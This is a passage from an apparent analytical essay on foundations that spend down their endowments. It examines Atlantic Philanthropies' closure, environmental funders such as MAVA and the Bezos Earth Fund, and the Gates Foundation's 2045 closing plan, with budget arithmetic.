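There was a good argument for the change. A grantee that receives its last money early has longer to plan, and a few more small payments may only postpone a struggling organisation's closure. But many grantees had prepared for a different timetable. One employee complained to Proscio that Atlantic had promised grantees plenty of notice and then kept moving the date forward. A colleague replied that staff had told grantees about each change honestly and early enough to adjust. Grantees' experiences probably varied, and Lurie acknowledges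 that some got mixed messages, particularly in countries with few other donors.

Atlantic started several of the new projects too late to look after them properly. One project, meant to prepare school students for jobs in health care, brought together organisations in Northern California that had never collaborated. Atlantic awarded the grants a few months before the responsible programme officer was due to leave. Problems appeared at once, and two of the grantees changed leaders. Because it was closing, Atlantic also decided to pay most of the money for these five-year grants within 18 months, which left it with less influence if the work went badly. Its few remaining staff had to spend a lot of time rescuing the project.

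Another late project, to raise capital for health care in poor communities, went much better. The departing programme officer arranged for the consultants who had helped design it to keep working with the grantee. The project met its targets, and other investors eventually put in three times as much as Atlantic had. The two cases suggest that a limited-life foundation can start risky work near its end if someone who understands the project stays on to supervise it.

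Atlantic's largest late commitment by far was $660 million, about 8 percent of everything it gave away, to the Atlantic Fellows in 2015 and 2016. These seven programmes train people working on problems such as dementia and racial inequality. Most are based at universities, and a central institute is in Oxford. The programmes were to continue long after Atlantic closed, so the trustees accepted something close to what one of them had called shadow perpetuity. The difference is that universities and other institutions now control the money, and Atlantic can't change the terms.

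### Keeping staff until the end

Healy expected the 2002 news of the closing to upset his staff, but they were much more worried about changes to their programmes. A job that would last 15 years seemed secure enough to them. Many employees outside the United States stayed because they had few other foundations to work for.

The risk grew as the end approached, and in 2012 Atlantic introduced a severance policy that rewarded long service. Senior managers received at least a year's pay. Employees who left early kept part of the package, and those who left within three months of their planned leaving date kept all of it, so they had little reason to hide a job search. In 2013 managers gave every employee an expected leaving date with at least six months' notice. Some were relieved because they had feared earlier dates. To limit disruption, Atlantic scheduled departures only for June and December.

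Atlantic also paid 80 to 100 percent of some departing employees' salaries for up to a year while they worked at other organisations in its fields. The receptionist was the first to take this up, moving to a human rights organisation and later receiving a permanent job offer there.

These measures seem to have worked, although Atlantic could afford more generous terms than most foundations. Its staff fell from 124 in 2010 to about 21 in early 2018. Managers could rarely predict their needs more than two years ahead. They cut the grants management team too quickly and had to add someone back. Steve McConnell, who ran the American programmes, thought Atlantic should have kept people a little longer to avoid rushing the last grants.

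### How grantees fared

Atlantic required most organisations to raise matching money for their final grants, hoping they would find donors to replace its funding. Strong fundraisers managed this easily. The American Civil Liberties Union matched a large grant with promises of future gifts from its supporters. Smaller groups often found one-time donations instead. Kavitha Mediratta, who ran Atlantic's work on school discipline, pointed out that matching could do harm. Most foundations support a group for a few years and then move on, so a grantee that brings in a new funder early to meet a deadline may lose that funder just when it needs the money. Atlantic eventually relaxed the requirement for some grantees and dropped it for a few.

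Atlantic also encouraged small organisations with similar aims to merge, especially in Ireland, where many of them depended on its funding. Merging would have saved overheads they could no longer afford, but few were willing to do more than work together. A funder that is about to leave has little to offer in return for such a painful step, and the directors of two small charities may both prefer to risk staying separate.

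Atlantic had more success when it planned an exit with a whole group of grantees. In South Africa it told gay and lesbian organisations that their funding would end in 2011. In October 2009 it brought them and two other international funders together for three days to work out how the movement would continue. On the last day the grantees met alone. They considered creating a community foundation that would collect money from many donors. Proscio saw the meeting as a possible model for the rest of Atlantic, though he was writing only months later and could not say how many of the groups would survive.

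Some types of grant left fewer problems behind. O'Brien preferred to pay for buildings, technology and projects with a clear end, because grants for extra staff raise an organisation's costs permanently. The Markey trustees had reached a similar conclusion. Atlantic put more than $2.8 billion, about a third of its giving, into capital projects, some of which gave its grantees permanent homes.

Atlantic eventually decided to try to preserve the changes its grantees had won rather than keep every grantee running. This was sensible, because a campaign group can close after its law passes without undoing the law. But laws and budgets still need defending, which a group that has closed cannot do.

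### What the money achieved

Atlantic accumulated about 600 evaluations and analytical papers, but they covered its work unevenly. The gaps were largest in the United States, where it spent $3.9 billion, nearly half its total, and where the evaluation executive post was vacant for some years.

The most rigorous studies came from Ireland and Northern Ireland, where Atlantic and the two governments used randomised trials to test services for children and families. Both governments later committed substantial money to expanding the services that had worked best. The trials are good evidence about those services, but they do not show what the governments would have funded without Atlantic.

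Atlantic spent $382 million in Vietnam, and Proscio's 2014 history estimates that its grants drew in more than $750 million from others, mainly the national government. That is about $2 for each dollar Atlantic spent, though some of the government's money would have gone to health care anyway. Proscio quotes the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, which had "absolutely no doubt" that Vietnam's public health system was better off for Atlantic's involvement, though the quoted statement doesn't measure the improvement. Atlantic's grantees also helped to secure a 2007 law that made helmets compulsory on motorbikes. Atlantic's former director in Vietnam described the foundation as one of many contributors to these changes.

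Handing work over to a government is safest when the government can afford it. When Atlantic wrote its first programme strategies in 2002, the Irish economy was booming. After the crash of 2008, the Irish state was nearly bankrupt and had much less money to replace Atlantic's.

Atlantic's work on American policy has had mixed results. It supported the campaign against executing people for crimes they committed as children, which the Supreme Court ruled unconstitutional in 2005. It was also a major funder of Health Care for America Now, which campaigned for the health insurance law that Congress passed in 2010 and that survived a repeal attempt in 2017. In both cases Atlantic was one supporter of a large movement, and nobody has isolated its contribution.

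Other gains proved easier to undo. Lurie lists a change in American policy towards Cuba among Atlantic's achievements. President Obama restored diplomatic relations in 2015, but in 2017 the Trump administration began tightening restrictions on travel and business again. Atlantic's campaign against harsh school discipline had persuaded a growing number of states and districts to change their rules, yet in 2018 the federal government withdrew guidance that had encouraged such changes. The funders Atlantic had led in opposing the death penalty stayed together after it left, but Lurie reports that the future of their work was uncertain.

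The last of the Duke histories, Proscio's *Harvest Time for The Atlantic Philanthropies*, covers 2017 to 2019. It includes case studies of two projects that "ran into shifting currents": the implementation of Ireland's national dementia strategy, and the Civic Participation Action Fund, an American advocacy organisation that Atlantic created in 2015 to promote racial equity and civic engagement.

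The fixed date made setbacks like these harder to deal with. When Donald Trump won the presidency, Atlantic had less than eight weeks of grantmaking left and had already committed nearly all its money. After Obama's election in 2008, it had been able to increase its American grants within months. By 2017 it could only finish paying the grants it had promised. A perpetual foundation could still have responded, though it might have responded badly or chosen not to.

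The Atlantic Fellows programmes will take longest to judge, because they select people early in their careers as leaders in the hope that they will change institutions over decades. As with the Markey Scholars, the selectors looked for people who were already promising, so the fellows' later success will not by itself show what the money added.

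## Environmental funders with end dates: Brainerd, MAVA, Chorus and the Bezos Earth Fund

Climate scientists often attach dates to their warnings. The best known is 2030. According to a 2018 report by the UN's climate panel, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions roughly in half by then to keep warming near 1.5°C. A funder that planned to spend everything by such a date would be timing its gifts to a forecast, which none of the foundations described so far did.

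The Brainerd Foundation protected land and water in the American Northwest. MAVA paid for conservation in Switzerland, the Mediterranean and West Africa, and the Chorus Foundation supported community groups working on climate change in the United States. All three have closed. The Bezos Earth Fund, which Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos launched in 2020, has promised to spend $10 billion by 2030.

### Who chose the dates

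Paul Brainerd, a software entrepreneur, started his foundation in Seattle in 1995. In 2008 he decided that it should close, because he thought ecological problems were urgent and wanted to see results in his lifetime. The closing date was based on money and programme plans. According to Alliance magazine's *Sense of urgency prompts Brainerd sunset*, the foundation planned to almost double its grants of $2.5 million a year, which would exhaust the endowment around 2020. By 2015 the trustees had settled on 2020 because it left enough time for their final programmes, according to the case studies published alongside Loh and Buteau's report.

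Luc Hoffmann, whose family controlled the drug company Roche, founded MAVA in 1994 and planned its end so that his heirs could choose their own causes. A forecast played no part in setting the date. MAVA's director general, Mansson, adds in *The Experiences of a Foundation With a Limited Life* (2020) that regulators had refused to let MAVA broaden its mission to suit younger members of the family. She lists a sense of urgency among the benefits of closing, so MAVA's urgency came from its deadline.

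At Chorus, a forecast of damage did affect the timing. Farhad Ebrahimi, who founded it in 2006 with inherited money, told NCRP (2023), a group that monitors American philanthropy, that he had always meant to close it in his lifetime rather than pass it on to his children. The urgency of his grantees' climate work later led him to turn this vague intention into a ten-year plan ending in 2023. He also mentioned "tipping points" in inequality and democracy, so climate science was only part of the reason, and he did not base the year on any climate forecast.

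Only the Bezos Earth Fund has an end date that matches a scientific deadline. Bezos announced his pledge in February 2020, and Fortune's *Jeff Bezos’s climate fund names CEO and vows to spend $10 billion* (2021) reported the 2030 goal a year later, when the new chief executive, Andrew Steer, described it on Twitter. The fund's website links the date to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which governments had agreed to meet by 2030. Inside Philanthropy's *Getting to Know the Bezos Earth Fund* links it to the need to halve emissions. Both explanations are reasonable, but a ten-year programme starting in 2020 would end in 2030 anyway.

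The 2030 emissions date is also a target rather than a forecast, based on how fast emissions must fall to keep warming near 1.5°C. If the world misses it, limiting warming to 1.8°C instead of 2°C will still be worth paying for. A forecast of when advanced AI will arrive is different, because grants made after its arrival might have nothing left to influence.

### Brainerd's last five years

Brainerd had $18.2 million in 2015. At a 5 percent return, the level-payment formula gives annual spending of $4.2 million for five years. Grantable's online profile *The Brainerd Foundation* lists expenses of $4.2 million in 2020 and remaining assets of $1.6 million. On those figures, a foundation with two full-time and four part-time employees ended very close to plan, without the cash shortage that Atlantic feared in 2009.

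The trustees used the last five years for three "sunset initiatives", which aimed to recruit new conservation donors, train young leaders and help advocacy groups try new methods. To pay for these, they gradually stopped funding many existing grantees. This was risky because they were moving money from groups they knew to new programmes that they would not be there to correct. They reduced the risk by asking grantees at a 2015 workshop what would strengthen the field. The foundation then set up a fund for experiments in advocacy, and a year later it brought the grantees back to compare results.

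Brainerd gave each grantee at least a year's notice before its final grant and let it help decide what form the grant took. One applicant asked for money for a new project and instead received a grant to strengthen the organisation itself. Brainerd also found that multi-year grants made it clearer to grantees that the foundation would close, according to Arabella Advisors' *Before Sunset* (2022). Of the 98 Brainerd grants that Grantable lists for 2020, 72 were for less than $50,000. The largest, $1 million, went to the Oregon Community Foundation, which may have passed some of it on after Brainerd closed.

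Brainerd normally commissioned a large outside evaluation every five years, but it put off the last one because there was no time left to change course. This made sense for the foundation, but other funders could have used the findings. Without an evaluation, it is hard to say whether the initiatives attracted new donors or merely occupied the foundation's last five years.

### Dependence in a small field

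MAVA was much larger, with a budget of about $80 million a year. Its money came from dividends on Roche shares, under an arrangement that ended in 2022, so it had no endowment to run down. Hoffmann believed in paying for important work whether or not anyone else would, so MAVA often covered the whole cost of a large project and occasionally of an entire organisation. This let grantees start quickly but gave them little reason to look for other donors.

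At the end of 2018, 47 percent of MAVA's grantees relied on it for at least 30 percent of their funding. Atlantic's managers had found 36 percent of grantees dependent, using a slightly higher threshold. Yet in a 2018 survey, 85 percent of MAVA's grantees were confident or very confident that they could replace its money. Of the former grantees MAVA surveyed, 75 percent said their work had shrunk or, in rare cases, stopped when the funding ended.

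The two groups may not be comparable, since MAVA may have dropped some former grantees because their work was weaker. But former grantees also had the advantage of leaving at different times, whereas the remaining grantees all lost MAVA's money in 2022 and had to approach many of the same donors. The experience of former grantees could therefore understate the problem as easily as exaggerate it.

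MAVA set aside $50 million, about 12 percent of the budget for its final six years, to help grantees survive. It paid for fundraising help, leadership training and ways of earning income, and it stopped being the only funder of large programmes. The pandemic then set these plans back. New donors postponed decisions, and groups that had earned money from international volunteers watching over turtle nests lost that income. MAVA gave emergency grants, which kept organisations running but could make them more dependent.

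Some of the difficulty was MAVA's own fault. It did not actively tell grantees about the closing until 2015, and at first it said it was not sure what would happen in 2022. Many assumed nothing would change. In 2020 a minority still expected the Hoffmann family to go on paying, and one person asked Mansson how to "access the Hoffmann family money" after the closing. Their doubts that the money would end were understandable, because Hoffmann's heirs were still rich and still giving, whereas the universities funded by the Markey trust knew it would have nothing left.

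The fixed date also caused problems for conservation projects that started late. A West African programme fell so far behind that MAVA dropped several parts of it, even though its staff and grantees thought they were important. A foundation without a closing date could have given the programme more time.

MAVA stopped making grants at the end of 2022 and closed in June 2023, having granted 1.14 billion Swiss francs. It says on its website that nothing replaced it. It estimates that other funders had put up about 100 million francs to continue the work, a little more than MAVA used to spend in a year. Some of that money might have come anyway. MAVA also left behind Partners for a New Economy, a group of funders it had helped found in 2015. MAVA's president asked the group to take the lead on economic reform.

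There is little evidence from after the closure. Researchers at the University of Basel followed the process at MAVA's invitation, but *Sunset Foundations*, from the university's Center for Philanthropy Studies, is a manual for people who run closing foundations. No public survey seems to show how the grantees have fared since 2023, so outsiders can't check whether the 85 percent were right.

Grantees of funders other than MAVA have also faced the risk of depending on a few donors. In 2025 the Earth Fund stopped supporting the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks whether companies' climate plans match the Paris agreement. The Earth Fund and one other donor had supplied 61 percent of the initiative's funding the year before, according to Mother Jones' *Jeff Bezos’ Earth Fund Cuts Off a Key Nonprofit*. Climate work has never received more than about 2 percent of all philanthropy,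 so an organisation that loses a main funder has few others to ask. Having several funders reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In a survey of nonprofits published by Atlantic Philanthropies (2019), 70 percent regarded no single foundation as critical, yet 80 percent had changed their programmes after a foundation left.

### Chorus's eight-year grants

Chorus dealt with its closing date by promising money unusually far ahead. In 2013 it committed $10 million over ten years to Eastern Kentucky, a coal region. In 2015 it promised Alaska, Buffalo (New York) and Richmond (California) at least $500,000 a year each for eight years. The four commitments came to at least $22 million. Ebrahimi explains in *What We’ve Learned After a Decade of Climate Funding* that the main grantees could spend their money as they chose, while other grants went to their allies nearby.

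A group with eight years of guaranteed income can hire people and make plans without reapplying every year, and it knows from the start when the money will stop. By guaranteeing that income, Chorus gave up much of its freedom to redirect its grants. If new evidence in 2018 had favoured a completely different response to climate change, the foundation would already have promised most of its remaining grants elsewhere. The grantees could change their plans because the money was unrestricted, but a community group in Buffalo would not have switched to battery research.

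Ebrahimi admits that Chorus made mistakes in its early years, when it had no clear idea of what climate work to support, but he does not list them. He regrets how it chose the three communities, because many applicants put in a lot of work for nothing and the process favoured those already best prepared to apply. He concluded that Chorus should also have offered shorter grants to help other communities get ready.

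He made his most important admission later, in an essay with Ash-Lee Woodard Henderson for a series that Chorus sponsored in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They write that the original plan did not include making grantees less dependent on philanthropy, and that Chorus would do this differently if it could start again. If a funder pays for land, loan funds or small endowments, these go on producing income after it closes, whereas grants for running costs leave a gap when they stop. They claim that Chorus's long commitments persuaded other funders to give more to the same groups, which would have reduced the gap, but they give no figures.

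### An Earth Fund behind schedule

The Earth Fund's first round of grants, in 2020, totalled $791 million, equal to half of all climate grants awarded the year before. Since then it has granted an average of about $280 million a year. The later totals in this table come from a count by Si (2024) for the news site Devex and from two Fortune articles, Lake's *Jeff Bezos pledged $10 billion for climate change* (2026) and Lake's *Jeff Bezos is giving $25 million to protect the Pacific* (2026). The last column assumes spending at a constant rate from the launch to the end of 2030.

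| Date | Total granted | Total at a level pace |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| May 2024 | $1.7 billion | $3.9 billion |
| April 2026 | $2.3 billion | $5.7 billion |
| September 2026 | $2.4 billion | $6.1 billion |

*Jeff Bezos’ $10-billion climate pledge is falling dangerously behind* (Elgin and Alexander 2026), published by Bloomberg in June 2026, put the share of the pledge "allocated" at 28 percent. The fund's own figure for money granted was only 24 percent that autumn, according to Mint's *Jeff Bezos gives $25 million to protect Pacific Ocean*. The difference is probably money the fund has promised but not yet awarded. For example, it pledged $100 million to the Pacific in 2023 and had awarded $63.3 million of it by September 2026.

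To finish on time, the Bezos Earth Fund would have to grant about $1.8 billion a year. It granted $183 million in 2025 and expected to grant at least $400 million in 2026, less than a quarter of the required rate. If it built up steadily from $400 million, its grants would have to grow by more than 70 percent a year and reach about $3.5 billion in 2030, more than double what all climate funders together gave in 2019. If it succeeded, its grantees would face MAVA's problem on a far larger scale.

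Bezos Earth Fund officials say they still intend to spend the full $10 billion by the end of 2030. Kelly Levin, the fund's chief of science, says they take time to understand a field before entering it. That is a good reason to start slowly, but the fund has had more than six years, and Elgin and Alexander found no new plan to speed up.

The fund has changed direction as well as pace. Tom Taylor, a former head of Amazon's Alexa division, became chief executive in 2025. That October the fund awarded $30 million for uses of AI in environmental work. Its grants in 2026 included $34 million for new clothing materials and $100 million for parks on unused land in eight American cities. It also gave $100 million to an alliance of nine funders trying to save endangered species (Lake, *The Bezos Earth Fund has given away $2.4 billion*, 2026). City parks and new textiles may be worth funding, but they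 seem unlikely to do much to halve emissions by 2030.

One early programme shows how a change of government can defeat a plan with a deadline. The fund committed more than $37 million to help make every American school bus electric by 2030, counting on federal subsidies. The new government delayed or halted that support. The fund has since added only $6 million, and barely 1 percent of school buses are electric. Taylor said in March 2026 that the fund could not fill in for the US government.

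### If the problem outlasts the money

Nobody at the three closed foundations expected to finish the work, and none of the foundations planned to hold money back for later. They tried to prepare other people to continue. Brainerd looked for new donors, MAVA trained leaders and organised groups of funders, and Chorus hoped that communities would build their own institutions for deciding how to spend money. The Earth Fund talks about changing whole economic systems this decade but has said little about who will fund its grantees after 2030.

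A funder that spends quickly can reply that later money cannot undo some kinds of damage. An extinct species does not come back, and a rainforest that has dried out may never recover. The Earth Fund used this argument in November 2026 when it announced more than $100 million for the Amazon. Lake (2026), in *Jeff Bezos promised $10 billion for climate and nature by 2030*, cites an estimate in *Nature* that by 2050 up to 47 percent of the Amazon's forests could face stresses that could push them past a tipping point.

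The irreversibility of environmental damage is not enough to show that a donor should spend now. Suppose it costs $100 to protect a hectare of forest today. A donor who instead invests the $100 for ten years at a 5 percent return will have $163, enough to protect 63 percent more land if the price has not changed. Some forest will be permanently lost in the meantime, but the donor may still protect more in total. Spending now is better if the cost of protection rises by more than 5 percent a year, if the most valuable forest will be lost first, or if losing some forest helps to destroy the rest. Tipping points are an example of the last case, which makes them the best argument for spending quickly.

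The argument is weaker for carbon dioxide, because long-term warming depends mainly on the total amount ever emitted. Preventing a tonne of emissions in 2036 does nearly as much to limit the final temperature as preventing one in 2026, and may cost less because of better technology. Early grants have an advantage when they change what other people do for decades, for example by helping a new technology become cheap. The school-bus programme attempted this, but it depended on government policy, which later changed.

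If the Earth Fund believes its own warning that the window for action is closing, it should have spent more of its money early instead of leaving most of it for the last four years. Its slow spending did have one accidental benefit, which is that the fund still had about three-quarters of its money when federal support for climate work collapsed. At a level pace, it would have had about 40 percent left by September 2026. A dollar for climate work may now do more good than it did in 2021 because so much other funding has gone, but the fund can take advantage of this only if it starts spending much faster.

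## The Gates Foundation's plan to close in 2045

The Gates Foundation has promised to spend 20 times as much as the Bezos Earth Fund, and it was already spending at almost the planned rate when it set its closing date. Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates started the foundation in 2000. It works mainly on health in poor countries and is due to close on 31 December 2045. With 19 years left, nobody can yet judge the plan's results, but the reasons for it and the money behind it are easier to assess.

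### How the date moved

In November 2006, a few months after the investor Warren Buffett pledged it $31 billion, the foundation announced when it would close. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gates Foundation Announces That It Doesn’t Plan to Operate Forever* (2006) reported that it would close 50 years after the death of the last of its three trustees, Bill, Melinda and Buffett. The foundation's own statement, quoted in Mail & Guardian's *Gates foundation won’t live forever* (2006), counted from the deaths of Bill and Melinda only. The difference was unlikely to affect the closing date, since Buffett was 76 and Melinda was 42.

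| Announced | Closing rule | Likely closing year |
|---|---|---|
| November 2006 | 50 years after the last trustee's death | About 2104, if French Gates lives to 90 |
| Later rule, replaced in 2025 | 20 years after Bill Gates's death | About 2065, if he lives to 90 |
| Late 2022 | Within 25 years | By about 2047 |
| May 2025 | A fixed date | 31 December 2045 |

In 2006 the foundation said it wanted to do as much as possible, as soon as possible, on a few issues, and to use all its money this century. Its chief executive, Patty Stonesifer, described the attitude as "roll up your sleeves and get it done now". But the foundation's rule for closing did not require it to act that quickly, and could have kept it open into the next century. Like Rosenwald's rule, it set a deadline based on when somebody died, but it allowed twice as long after the death.

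Reports of the 2025 announcement, including *Gates Foundation to Spend $200 billion on 20-Year Path to Closing Down* (Cullinan, 2025), mention the 20-year rule. But Gates had already said in late 2022 that the foundation would spend down within 25 years, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Think the Gates Foundation Is Too Influential?* The 2025 decision therefore moved the closing to about 20 years earlier than under the formal rule, but only about two years earlier than Gates had last said in public. Its main effects were to set an exact closing date and commit nearly all of his fortune.

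### Aid cuts and AI as reasons for 2045

In the post announcing the date, Gates quoted Andrew Carnegie's line "the man who dies thus rich dies disgraced" and called Chuck Feeney one of his heroes. He wrote that there were too many urgent problems for him to hold on to the money. He also thought the foundation could reach its goals sooner if it spent more on its most important work and gave its partners more certainty.

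The foundation summed up its reasons as "urgency and opportunity". It saw urgency partly because the United States, Britain, France and other governments were cutting aid by tens of billions of dollars. It saw opportunity in new technology and 25 years of progress in global health. eNCA's *Gates Foundation to spend $200 bn through 2045* reports that the foundation cited both the aid cuts and advances in AI that could improve people's lives.

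AI gave Gates a reason for optimism, but he did not base the 2045 closing date on an AI forecast. When an interviewer asked why he had picked that year, he said there would be "more rich people" by then, who would have seen what AI and governments had and hadn't done, according to The Conduit's *Bill Gates announces a $200bn giveaway*. He will also turn 90 that year.

The cuts in aid are a stronger reason than AI to spend sooner. When a government stops paying for a clinic, patients go without treatment that year. Better technology can be a reason to wait, because if AI makes drug discovery much cheaper, a dollar will buy more research in 2040 than in 2026. Better technology favours early spending mainly if early money changes who benefits from it.

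The foundation made that case in September 2026, when it promised to spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years. Gates argued that companies would otherwise build the best tools first for the people most able to pay, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026). Education and health care will each get about 40 percent of the money. Farming and shared resources, such as data in languages that AI tools handle badly, will each get 10 percent. At $500 million a year, the programme will use less than 6 percent of the foundation's budget.

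### Where the $200 billion comes from

In May 2025 the foundation had an endowment of $77 billion. Gates promised to give it 99 percent of his remaining fortune over time, a pledge then worth about $107 billion, according to Associated Press' *Bill Gates pledges remaining fortune to Gates Foundation* (2025). Together these come to $184 billion. Fortune reports that the $200 billion also includes projected investment growth.

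Gates told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*In His Own Words*, 2025) that he is keeping some money for his children and himself. He also still separately funds work on energy and Alzheimer's disease. Any profits from those ventures will go to the foundation, so the size of his final gift depends partly on how well they do.

Twenty years at $9 billion a year comes to $180 billion, $20 billion short of the promised $200 billion. Adding the 2025 budget of $8.74 billion brings the total to about $189 billion. Neither Gates's post nor the foundation's statement on its 2026 budget reconciles the figures year by year. The closest to an explanation is Gates's remark that the exact amount "will depend on the markets and inflation".

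Raising the payments with inflation could alone close the gap. If the $9 billion rises by 1.1 percent a year, the 20 payments add up to $200 billion, and if it rises by 2.5 percent a year, they add up to $230 billion. If it stays at $9 billion while prices rise by 2.5 percent a year, the 2045 payment will buy only what $5.6 billion buys in 2026.

The planned spending looks small relative to the money available. At a 5 percent return, $184 billion would fund equal payments of $14.8 billion a year for 20 years, or $295 billion in all. Even a $9 billion budget that rises by 2.5 percent every year would need only about $138 billion at the start. If the estimate of Gates's wealth is right and markets do reasonably well, the foundation will have to raise its spending well above $9 billion a year or have a lot of money left in 2045.

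Some caution is reasonable, because most of the $184 billion still belonged to Gates himself and its value could fall. The Gates Foundation describes the money as "estimated to be spent by the end of 2045, roughly" on its page about the trust that holds the endowment.

The margin became important in July 2026, when Buffett left the foundation out of his annual gifts for the first time since 2006. According to Business Standard's *Warren Buffett cuts ties with Gates Foundation after Epstein disclosures*, he had given it more than $4.5 billion the year before, half its annual budget, and more than $47 billion in total. The foundation replied that Gates's commitment left it in a "position of financial strength" until 2045.

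The arithmetic supports that reply. At a 5 percent return, the $77 billion endowment can pay out $6.2 billion a year for 20 years without new gifts. To raise that to a steady $9 billion a year, Gates would have to add about $35 billion in today's money, a third of what he has promised. Buffett's decision makes the foundation more dependent on Gates, but it does not endanger the current level of spending.

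Gates is also the trustee of the trust, which makes him the only board member who oversees both grants and investments. The rest of the foundation's board and its staff have no influence over the investments and know only what the trust must disclose publicly. This separation suits a foundation that spends a steady share of its assets, but it is riskier during a spend-down, as Atlantic's board learned in 2009.

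### Controls on spending and staff

The board approved the $9 billion budget in January 2026, 3 percent more than the budget for 2025. In 2022 the foundation had announced that it would raise its payout from nearly $6 billion to $9 billion by 2026, so it had planned the increase before it set 2045 as its closing date.

The new measure capped operating costs, which include salaries, offices, travel and computer systems, at $1.25 billion a year, or about 14 percent of the budget (Gates Foundation, 2026). These costs were about 13 percent of spending in 2024, and the foundation projected that they would approach 18 percent by the end of the decade if it did nothing.

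If the foundation's projection is right, costs would otherwise reach 18 percent of a $9 billion budget, or $1.62 billion, by 2030. The cap would then save about $370 million a year, or 4 percent of the budget. If costs had stayed at 13 percent, they would have been $1.17 billion, already below the cap. The cap therefore does more to prevent growth in costs than to reduce them, although it becomes stricter as prices rise because it is fixed in dollars.

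The Markey trust kept its costs to about 5 percent, but the Gates Foundation has offices on four continents and works closely with governments. Spending a lower percentage on costs would not necessarily mean better grants.

To stay under the cap, the foundation plans to cut up to 500 of its 2,375 posts by 2030, including some that are vacant. *One year after Bill Gates surprised with the choice to close his foundation by 2045* (Beasley, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Mark Suzman, called 500 a maximum and hoped the final number would be smaller. He said managers would adjust the target every year. That flexibility may help the foundation avoid cutting teams too quickly, as Atlantic did. The foundation is also moving much of its work on HIV and tuberculosis from Seattle to its African offices.

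Suzman's staff began planning for the closure much earlier than Atlantic's staff did. Suzman published no annual letter in 2025 because the foundation was quietly working on its plan, according to Devex's *Gates doubles down on goals in a world weighed down by crisis*.

### Three goals that depend on governments

The foundation spends about 70 percent of its budget on the first two of its three goals. Most of the rest goes to education in the United States and farming in poorer countries.

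| Goal for 2045 | What the foundation can pay for largely by itself | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| No mother, baby or child dies of a preventable cause | Research on nutrition, vaccines and safer births | Governments that pay for clinics, health workers and routine vaccination |
| The next generation grows up free of deadly infectious diseases | Development of drugs, vaccines and ways to reduce mosquito numbers | American money for polio, and health ministries that will use the new tools |
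| Hundreds of millions of people escape poverty | Better seeds and AI tools for farmers and teachers | African governments with money to invest, relief from heavy debts, and American public schools |

All three goals depend on governments, most of all when a new treatment has to reach everyone who needs it. Gates credits the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Global Fund with saving more than 80 million lives. The foundation helped create both, but governments provide most of their money. Gates wrote that the world will not eradicate polio without American funding, and that no philanthropic organisation can make up for the cuts in aid. Suzman said AI could not make up for the cuts either, according to Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*.

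The goals are aspirations more than forecasts. Gates expects polio and Guinea worm to disappear within a few years, and he is optimistic about malaria and measles by 2045. On children's deaths, he specifically claims that the world knows how to halve the 2019 figure of 5 million a year, which would still leave 2.5 million. By November 2026 the Gates Foundation's *Foundation Fact Sheet* described the second goal as "controlling or eradicating deadly diseases". That is easier to achieve than a world free of deadly infections, because a controlled disease can still kill people.

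Deaths of children under five rose from 4.6 million in 2024 to 4.8 million in 2025, the first increase this century. To reach 2.5 million by 2045, deaths would have to fall by 3.2 percent a year, slightly faster than the average of 3 percent between 1990 and 2019.

Maternal deaths fell from about 443,000 in 2000 to 260,000 in 2023, according to World Health Organization estimates in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Bill Gates alerte sur le ralentissement de la baisse de la mortalité* (2026). The decline has slowed to about 2 percent a year, and meeting the UN's 2030 target would require 15 percent. Gates drew attention to the slowdown in November 2026. If deaths kept falling by 2 percent a year, about 167,000 women would die from pregnancy or childbirth in 2045.

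These figures don't show whether the plan is working. Gates blamed the rise in child deaths on cuts in aid from rich countries, according to GeekWire (2026). Deaths might have risen further without the foundation. If governments restore their aid and deaths fall again, it will be just as hard to tell how much the foundation contributed.

### One donor's power over global health

Critics have long complained that the foundation has too much influence for an organisation that answers to so few people. In 2006, after complaints that it listened to too narrow a range of opinions, it set up three advisory boards of outside experts. Suzman devoted his 2023 annual letter to whether it had too much influence. *How the Gates Foundation's CEO plans to shape its last 20 years* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Suzman was saying the foundation's influence had never been greater,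 but for the wrong reason, since governments had left it to carry more of the burden.

That answer explains why the foundation has become more powerful, but doesn't make it more accountable. In answers to the Associated Press quoted by Deseret News, French Gates described some mistakes that distant donors make. She said the foundation paid for community toilets in India that women avoided because they were dangerous to visit at night, and for vaccines in Vietnam whose packaging did not fit local refrigerators. Villagers can't punish a foundation for wasting money this way, as voters can punish a government.

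The foundation's dealings with Jeffrey Epstein, a convicted sex offender, raised similar doubts about who could restrain its founder. A law firm hired by the foundation found that Gates and his staff had met Epstein about 30 times between 2011 and 2014, although employees had expressed concerns. The firm found no evidence that the foundation had paid Epstein or broken the law (Pollard, 2026, *The Gates Foundation met with Epstein about 30 times despite staff concerns*).

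The affair may also have cost the foundation money. *Warren Buffett drops Gates Foundation from his annual donations* (Isidore, 2026) cites a report that Buffett was holding back his gift until the review was finished. Buffett said his decision to drop the foundation had more to do with his three children being ready to manage his fortune.

The foundation's power will end when it closes in 2045, and Rosenwald would have recognised this as an argument for limiting a foundation's life. Until then, its influence will probably grow if it keeps spending $9 billion a year and governments continue to withdraw.

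### What happens after 2045

The closure will also take away money that many organisations rely on. Lake (2026) points out in *Gates Foundation plans to give away $9 billion in 2026* that vaccines and disease eradication need years of work and coordination with governments. She suggests MacKenzie Scott as a possible successor. Scott has given away $26 billion in about five years, a little over $5 billion a year, and many of her gifts support American charities and universities.

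Gates hopes that faster giving will solve some problems outright and that his example will persuade other rich people to give more. Eradicating a disease suits his approach best, because nobody has to fund work against it afterwards. But a nearly eradicated disease can return when control programmes lose their funding. If malaria still exists in 2045, somebody will have to keep paying to contain it.

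To replace the Gates Foundation's money, other funders would need to give more than 100 times what MAVA spent each year. Gates staff have much longer to prepare than MAVA's did, but their published plans cover budgets and staffing in more detail than who will take over the work.

### Is 20 years urgent?

Suzman often points out that 20 years is still a long time, which weakens the claim that the plan responds to an emergency. The $9 billion budget is about 12 percent of the foundation's endowment, more than twice the legal minimum, but only 4.9 percent of the $184 billion that the endowment and Gates's fortune were worth together in May 2025. A perpetual foundation that already held all that money would spend about as much.

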